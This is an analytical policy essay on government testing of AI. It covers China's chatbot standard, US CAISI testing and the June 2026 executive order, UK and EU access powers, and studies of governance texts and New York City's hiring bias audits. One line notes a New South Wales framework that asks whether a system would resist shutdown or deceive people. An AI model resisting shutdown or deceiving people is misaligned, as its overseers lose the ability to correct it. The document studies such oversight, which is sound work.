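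The questions a chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it cannot pass by avoiding politics and has to discuss these subjects in terms the authorities accept. The list does not include biological weapons or loss of human control over a model, which are among the main concerns of the EU's Code of Practice.

The pass marks are averages, so they can hide a complete failure on one risk. The main bank must contain only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, which means about 25 in a sample of 1,000. The bank of questions to refuse must contain only 20 on the subject, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A chatbot that gave unsafe answers to all of these questions but made no other mistakes would pass both tests, scoring 97.5 per cent for safety and 96 per cent for refusals.

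The provider also has much freedom to choose questions. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130, so it can fill the other 870 places in the main bank with easy questions. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model during training. If the provider reuses those questions in the assessment, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

Officials can guard against this by asking their own questions. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. The Interim Measures require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

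### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

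According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them, whereas an ordinary version's refusal of a hacking task shows that the safeguard worked once.

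CAISI has published some of its findings, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the centre. A letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its results. Budd asked the White House to allow publication where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe models.

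### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump created a second route for testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. A developer can ask whether its model crosses the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These could include operators of critical infrastructure that want to fix their own weaknesses first.

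Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Press reports often count from the public release instead.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

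The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified, but its tests and thresholds are classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The government must store the models in high-security environments and log who uses them.

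The framework leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is a large gap, because testing before release would be especially useful for these models. Developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards.

In September the Trump administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records on the AI testing framework. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

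The White House has also sought more outside checks. In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on internal controls and independent audits. The commitment is "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that broke it would therefore mainly risk its reputation. The SI Force, a White House body, has since given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

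### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace these voluntary arrangements with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals would differ in how they handled the model that scored 41 and then 48 on the hacking tasks:

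- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the developer to get approval before release, so the government would have to accept the evidence first.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the company, where they could see both scores. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
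- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block the model but would not set binding federal safety standards, so the developer might not know in advance whether 48 was too high.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, developers already treat government review as a form of approval, even though the executive order disclaims any licence requirement.

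An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Republican sponsors, relied on independent audits and aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

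### The UK's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer, so it depends on companies to cooperate.

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. No British law required either company to give the institute access. Voluntary testing may also give a misleading picture of the industry if companies submit only the models they expect to do well.

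American policy could also limit the institute's access. Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners under the US framework. If they cannot, British testers may have to wait for models that American officials and companies are already using.

### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, which the British institute cannot do. The office can use this power when a developer has not supplied enough information to show whether it complies with the Act, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

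However, the AI Office does not have to test every model. If a developer reported only the score of 41 and nobody raised a concern, the office might never discover the score of 48.

The Commission negotiated for access to at least one model before it could impose such fines. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model that had caused concern in Washington and Brussels since April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A company may agree more readily when it knows that a legal power will soon take effect.

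The 2026 amending law also gave the Commission a role in testing some AI systems before sale. This mainly covers high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and that need an outside conformity assessment, such as some face recognition systems. The original proposal would have let the Commission pass the work to a notified body and charge the provider. The benefits scorer is not affected, because its provider built it on another company's model and may assess it internally.

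| | China | United States | United Kingdom | EU (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Not if it wants to offer a public service covered by the rules | Yes | Yes | Not without risking a fine |
| Who tests? | The provider; officials can check | CAISI; security agencies under the order | The AI Security Institute | The AI Office or its experts |
| Published pass mark | 90% safe answers, plus refusal rates | None | None | None |
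| After a bad result | The authorities can keep the service from opening | The order gives no power to block release | No power to block release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

### Secrets, independence and public authority

Governments have information that developers lack. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can test a model against methods that have never appeared in public. Publishing those tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on them.

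Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch an error. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already do secret work and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the government funds them, so they may be better at correcting an agency's technical errors than at resisting its wishes.

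A second argument is that a public tester, unlike the developer, earns nothing from a release. A coalition of campaign and consumer groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The groups want binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations.

But governments have their own interests. The executive order calls for American "global AI dominance", and its agencies want to use the models they test. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told The Morning Dispatch that if governments were using models with harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". A tester that needs a company's permission also has a reason to avoid offending it. The EU's power to demand access reduces the second problem, and publishing results would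 help with both.

Governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how much danger the public should accept, because government decisions bind everyone and voters can remove a government. But voters can judge a threshold only if they are allowed to see it. China publishes its thresholds, but its citizens cannot vote out the government that set them. None of the four arrangements combines a published threshold with a government that voters can remove.

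### Delay, expertise and political misuse

Developers worry that government tests will delay their products. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises them to consider whether their release plans should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A month can matter if a rival is about to release a similar model, but the order caps the wait at 30 days, and a developer can use the time to prepare for release. A licensing law with no deadline for a decision would worry developers more.

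Testing earlier in development would reduce the delay, but the White House has reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Late testing describes the released product more accurately, but serious faults are harder to fix by then, and the company has more reason to dispute the findings.

The lack of expertise is a more serious problem. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is one of three bodies responsible for setting up the secret tests. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. After these losses, the agency may have to accept a developer's explanations without being able to check them.

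Supporters can answer that the government can test a model without knowing how to build one, and that it has other experts. Budd calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise world-class and wants CAISI to work with the agency. This is a good answer for hacking, the only capability the order's secret tests cover. The NSA's experience would be much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or manipulate voters.

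The most serious objection is that a government could use safety tests to control speech or reward its friends. China's standard already lists some political speech as a safety risk, alongside terrorism and violence. The US order sets no criteria for who can be a trusted partner, so officials could give early access to companies they favour without having to explain why. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing these partners.

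The law can limit such abuse by naming the dangers that officials may test for and allowing companies to go to court. Article 92 requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and a developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts. The risk of abuse also depends on what is tested. A test of whether a model can break into a computer is hard to use against political opinions. A test for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's Code requires developers to assess, would be easier to misuse because officials would have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

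## What counts across many governance texts show

China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU get most of the attention, but many other governments have published rules or advice on testing AI. To find out which features are common, researchers collect and code large numbers of these texts. They split each text into provisions, ask the same questions about every provision, and count the answers.

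Suppose a law requires a provider to test its model for safety before release. A coder would record a duty on the provider, mandatory wording, a safety test, timing before release, and self-assessment, because the provider tests its own model. If a ministry's guide advises agencies to hire an auditor for their chatbots every year, the coder would record a duty on deployers, advisory wording, and an outside assessor. After a few hundred such decisions, the researchers know how often lawmakers ask for outside assessors.

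Counts of provisions in governance texts do not show how often outside assessments take place. They measure what lawmakers wrote, so a duty that every company ignores counts as much as one that every company obeys. They also depend on drafting style. If two governments adopt the same ten duties, but one spreads them over ten sections and the other puts them all in one, a researcher who counts sections could find ten provisions in the first country and one in the second.

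### General-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues counted provisions on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK. By their definition, none of the twenty has a developer of the most capable models, so each has to govern models built elsewhere.

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources and found 101 relevant texts containing 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reports. They also made 205 records of absence, each for a subject on which a completed search found no rule. A language model helped code about four in five of all these records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

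A provision counted as evaluation only if it directed someone to measure or check something specific. A duty to hold an annual audit did not qualify unless it specified what the auditor should examine. There were 136 qualifying provisions across sixteen jurisdictions.

| Feature | Provisions, out of 136 |
|---|---|
| In binding law | 6 |
| Self-assessment | 90 |
| Independent outside assessor | 30 |
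| Duty on a deployer | 43 |
| Duty on a provider | 40 |
| Duty on a national authority | 30 |
| Creates an institution or programme but requires no test | 23 |

One provision can have several of these features. Some, for example, let an organisation choose between assessing itself and hiring an outsider.

The six binding provisions make up about 4 per cent of those on evaluation, compared with 22 per cent across all four subjects in the study. By contrast, about half of the 90 provisions that prohibit a particular use of AI are binding. Schwab and colleagues note that bans cluster where older law already forbade the conduct, so a legislature only had to extend that law to AI. Few countries are likely to have had an older law on testing models that they could extend in the same way.

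Only two of the six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's law, apply to model developers. Of the other four, two create evaluation institutions without requiring anyone to evaluate anything, one covers the European Commission's own checks of certain systems before sale, and one requires audits of the impact assessments that Brazilian courts make of their AI. The paper is inconsistent about Article 30, however, because its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Whether the EU is alone in imposing one therefore depends on how Article 30 is coded.

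### Who checks, and against what

Self-assessment appears in three times as many provisions as independent assessment. Metcalf and colleagues worried that organisations which assess themselves will mostly clear themselves. The count indicates how much opportunity the rules give them to do so, but not whether the assessors are lenient.

Where lawmakers do ask for outside assessors, they have often borrowed the idea from another field. In its guidance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) advises licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, which is ordinary practice for any important supplier. In Dubai's financial free zone, a scheme for certifying AI systems relies on the data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers. Both arrangements depend on an authority that already supervised the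 organisations concerned, so they may be easier to enforce than a new AI law, but they apply only within that authority's field.

The near-even split between deployers and providers is more surprising, because a deployer is badly placed to look for dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model. Schwab and colleagues attribute the split to how most of these governments classify AI. These governments attach duties to systems based on their use, as the EU does for high-risk systems, and seldom to models based on their capabilities.

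The texts name sixteen kinds of check. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions. Only four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and only two call for testing human uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Uplift tests most directly address the fear that a model could turn an amateur into a capable attacker.

Governance texts rarely set a pass mark. Schwab and colleagues report that "in the great majority of provisions" the text names a test but leaves open the threshold, the benchmark and the conditions for failure. They give no figure, and their published list of coded fields has no entry for pass marks, so the finding rests on their reading of the texts, not a count. China's pass marks do not contradict it because China is outside the sample.

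### Where the results go

For risk assessments, the study does count how many provisions require the assessor to send the result to a named authority. The count covers only assessments of risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause very serious harm. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on such assessments. Fewer than a quarter of these provisions require the result to be sent to a named authority. The researchers coded 65 per cent as not requiring this and the rest as silent.

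This is less serious than it sounds, because 46 per cent of the provisions put the duty on a public authority, which already has the results of its own assessments. The problem is with companies, which can keep their assessments in their own files, but the paper gives no separate percentage for them. A weakness of public authorities' assessments is that they mostly cover models people are already using, because none of the provisions specifically requires an authority to assess a model before release.

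Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The institutes in the UK, Canada, Japan and elsewhere can test a model and report a danger, but they cannot order the developer to fix it. Schwab and colleagues see this as a gap more in legal authority than in technical skill, and one that each country could close without waiting for an international agreement.

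### Four families of regime

Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions into four families by who has to evaluate and with what force.

- The EU places a binding duty on the provider.
- In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state builds the capacity to test, and providers take part by agreement. Japan also works through purchasing: suppliers of generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements, with a further check after a major update to the model.
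- Singapore and India publish methods and leave others to apply them. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit even names specific technical attacks to try, but nobody has to use it.
- Australia and the UAE rely on bodies that already had power over the organisations in question. New South Wales, for instance, requires its own agencies to use an assessment framework that asks whether a system would resist shutdown or deceive people.

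Suppose a new model is very good at hacking. In the EU, the Commission could restrict it. British testers could warn the developer and hope it cooperates. In Singapore, the model might never have been tested. An agency in New South Wales could refuse to use the model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would put them in the same family as the EU. None had passed when the study closed on 30 July 2026, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

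### What the study leaves out

Guidance can affect conduct without being binding law, so a count of binding provisions can understate its force. An expert told the researchers that Japanese organisations read a ministry's guidance as an order to "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance risks its licence. Binding duties may also go unenforced elsewhere, and the study would not detect that either.

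The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for variety and warn against generalising from them. They excluded defence and national security, where much testing probably happens in secret. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's regime comes out as the most complete.

The study covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it leaves out the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which deals with AI as a whole. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about duties on narrower systems, such as a city's benefits-scoring system. The study included twelve texts only because they define generative AI, and these could have skewed the results towards advice for users. When Schwab and colleagues removed them, the main pattern became stronger.

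### Evaluation in acts of Congress

AGORA, a database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, mainly covers the United States, which Schwab and colleagues left out. ETO labels each document with the strategies it contains. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025, most of them from the annual defence authorisation acts.

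The five most common strategies in these laws are evaluations, government studies, financial and other support, meetings of interested parties, and plans for further rules. The laws rarely set requirements for how an AI system must perform, so Congress has often asked for evaluations without demanding much of the people who build the systems.

ETO's example of an impact assessment is a 2021 provision that tells the US Coast Guard to regularly assess uncrewed vessels and satellite tracking and report on how they affect its missions. Its example of a conformity assessment is a provision requiring the Pentagon to set up a process for quickly checking whether commercial products meet military needs. Other evaluations range from a study of how smart manufacturing affects factory jobs to certifying that uncrewed vessels meet legal requirements. The certification resembles what the AI Act means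 by conformity assessment. The Coast Guard assessment is closer to market research and adds no duties for the companies that make the technology.

ETO suggests that lawmakers may prefer broad evaluations because the science of testing AI is young and changes quickly. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the texts come from a defence act, which mainly instructs the armed forces and so would naturally tell them to study technology they might buy. The count is good evidence of how Congress has used the word "evaluation", but much weaker evidence of what Congress would require of private companies.

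### A map coded by language models

*The MIT AI Governance Map*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses language models to classify more than 1,000 documents from the 23 March 2026 version of the AGORA database. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted the approach on about 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). The MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, lists the categories, which include the actors a document covers, the stages of an AI system's life, and whether the document is a proposal or a law in force.

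These categories fit the subject well because a developer's duty before release differs greatly from a hospital's duty after purchase, and a bill that never passed imposes no duty. But most of the documents are American, so a tally by actor or stage mainly describes American lawmaking. The MIT team calls the patterns indicative. It has evaluated the method's reliability and makes spot checks, but it has not finished a systematic validation.

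Coding errors distort counts of rare duties most. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, 50 require a test before release. A language model correctly identifies 45 of them but wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 48 documents. The map would then show 93 documents with the duty, nearly twice the true number, and more than half would be mistakes. Schwab and colleagues reduced this risk by having a person check every record, which is feasible for a few hundred provisions but takes much longer for a thousand whole documents.

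### From assessment to disclosure in the US states

Most American AI rules for private companies come from the states. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a study for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how companies develop or use AI. About 9 per cent became law.

The study found a move away from duties such as impact assessments and towards disclosure. Eight of the laws and regulations adopted in 2025 require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or when one is involved in a decision about them. No state passed a new general law on high-risk AI. Connecticut's senate started with such a bill and narrowed it mainly to transparency, but it still failed. California and New York also omitted outside audits from their laws on the most capable models.

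A duty to disclose testing does not ensure that anyone has tested the system. Draft privacy rules in New Jersey, for example, would make companies tell consumers about any evaluation of an automated system for accuracy, fairness or bias. A company that had never evaluated its system could presumably comply by saying so.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the count of 210 bills suggests. The number of new broad laws fell only from one in 2024, Colorado's, to none in 2025, and Colorado has since replaced its law with a much narrower one. A count of new AI laws would also miss some impact assessment duties. According to Gluck and colleagues, some states kept such duties when they amended their general privacy laws to cover automated decisions.

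Chatbots became a focus of state legislation in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across the states, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of the year. A slide deck by the law firm FKKS, *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, contrasts the "targeted measures" of 2025 with "sweeping approaches on key policy areas" in 2026.

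Some of the new proposals bring assessment back. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes two California bills that would require operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children every year. Independent auditors would also examine the chatbots and report to the attorney general. Each bill had passed one chamber by the end of May. Illinois went further in July by making audits compulsory for large developers, although AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The 2025 move towards disclosure may not last.

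### Comparing the counts

In the counts by Schwab and colleagues, ETO, and Gluck and colleagues, lawmakers ask for studies, assessments and information far more often than they set a result that a system must reach. The counts cover different governments, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. The MIT map could add little independent support because it draws on the same database as ETO.

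The numbers cannot be combined, because each study defines "evaluation" differently. ETO would count the city's fundamental rights impact assessment of its benefits scorer as an evaluation, since ETO's definition includes any systematic forecast of an AI system's effects before use. Gluck and colleagues would count a similar duty on a company as a governance requirement, a type that was declining in 2025. Schwab and colleagues would probably not count the assessment at all, because their category for risk assessment covers only dangers on the scale of a sector or a society, and their list of evaluation methods does not include impact assessments. An audit of the city's assessment could qualify as evaluation, though, as one did for the Brazilian courts.

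Trackers also start from different lists of bills. Gluck and colleagues left out bills that mention AI only in passing or are unlikely to affect companies, so they tracked 210 state bills in a year when other trackers counted more than 1,000. The same twenty laws would be about 10 per cent of the shorter list and at most 2 per cent of the longer one.

A more useful count would code what follows once a duty has been carried out. For evaluations, Schwab and colleagues recorded the type of check, the timing, the assessor and the thing examined, but not the pass mark, who receives the result or what happens if it is bad. A benefits applicant would most need to know these details, because they determine whether a city that finds too many wrongful refusals has to do anything about them.

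## What checks of compliance found

Researchers can check whether organisations obey these duties by looking for the document the law requires, judging its quality, or finding out what the organisation actually did. These checks can give different results. A company could post a flawless report on its hiring software while its recruiters use the software in a way the report never covered. Another company may post nothing because it doesn't use such software. Researchers mostly check documents, because outsiders can rarely see anything else.

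### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to assess job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law applies to jobs at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to one. The employer is responsible for the audit, though the company that sells the tool may arrange it.

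The auditor must be independent. An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must then publish a summary of the audit on the careers pages of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

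DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two supermarket chains rent the same CV ranker. A chain that gives the ranking more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one that weighs it equally with experience and references does not. Applicants to both chains face the same software, and outsiders cannot see how either chain weighs the ranking.

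### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The supermarket chain in the Colorado example selected 80 of 400 men and 48 of 400 women for interview. The selection rates are 20 per cent and 12 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

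US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The chain would have had to select at least 64 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule or any other pass mark, and DCWP tells employers that the law requires no particular action on the results. The chain could publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the ranker. Other discrimination laws still apply, though, and the published ratio would help anyone who wanted to sue.

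For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

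### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked everything the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

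| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell a breach from a case where the law does not apply. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, only some of which involve a breach, so they reject the conclusion that 95 per cent of employers broke the law.

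| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
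| It sends its notices by email or post | No; this explains a missing notice, not a missing audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. A search for audits would miss this effect of the law.

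The sample also leans towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The finding about job seekers is firmer, because ordinary applicants would be unlikely to do better than the trained students did. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they took for audits were audits.

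### When silence is cheaper

The audits that employers posted were mostly favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to post them. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

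Coglianese and Lazer's model helps to explain why. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. Suppose the supermarket chain's lawyers think that publishing a ratio of 0.6 would add a 2 per cent chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case. Publishing then has an expected cost of $100,000, so hiding the audit is cheaper unless the chain thinks the chance of paying the full fine is above about 18 per cent. The maximum could be much higher, because the law does not specify whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation, but even a large fine will not deter a company that has almost no chance of paying it.

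A pass mark might have made publishing either more or less attractive. The chain could not lawfully have kept a ranker that scored 0.6, so it would have had even more to lose by publishing. But an employer whose tool passed could have cited an official result in court.

### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Nearly all of these companies use software to manage job applications, but the law doesn't cover all such software, so this low figure has the same weakness as the Cornell count.

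At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits, whereas Wright and colleagues found only 9 such ratios out of 386. The gap is partly because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. The 13 distinct reports in their study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, a report with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio about half the time (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). This doesn't explain the whole gap, because a report can contain several audits, so each audit has fewer ratios. Low results were probably more common in the larger and later collection.

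The bigger problem is missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *n* is the number of known applicants in a group, *s* the number of them selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

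*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose another chain selects 80 of 400 men and 72 of 400 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. A further 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the rate for women would be 72 ÷ 500, or 14.4 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. On the same assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Employers may not guess the missing data, because DCWP forbids audits based on inferred sex or race.

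Other faults are harder to excuse:

- In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.
- In 54 per cent, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rules require.
- About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of these audits relied on scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about how the tool treats people.

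Some audits also pool data from several employers, as the rules allow. A supermarket that posts a pooled audit may publish figures drawn almost entirely from banks and airlines, and readers usually cannot tell where the data came from.

Many of these audits nevertheless comply with the law. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can therefore follow every rule and still produce a figure that would not help an applicant decide whether to trust the tool.

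The annual duty is also difficult to check. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have dropped their tools, skipped the audit or hidden it. Some employers that published a new report put it at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file all audits with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones.

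### How the city enforced the law

An agency can demand records that a student cannot, so it could in principle resolve null compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer suspected of the breach. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.)

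The Comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting of results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. No hearing has tested the potential breaches, but the gap between the two reviews is too large to attribute to differences in judgment.

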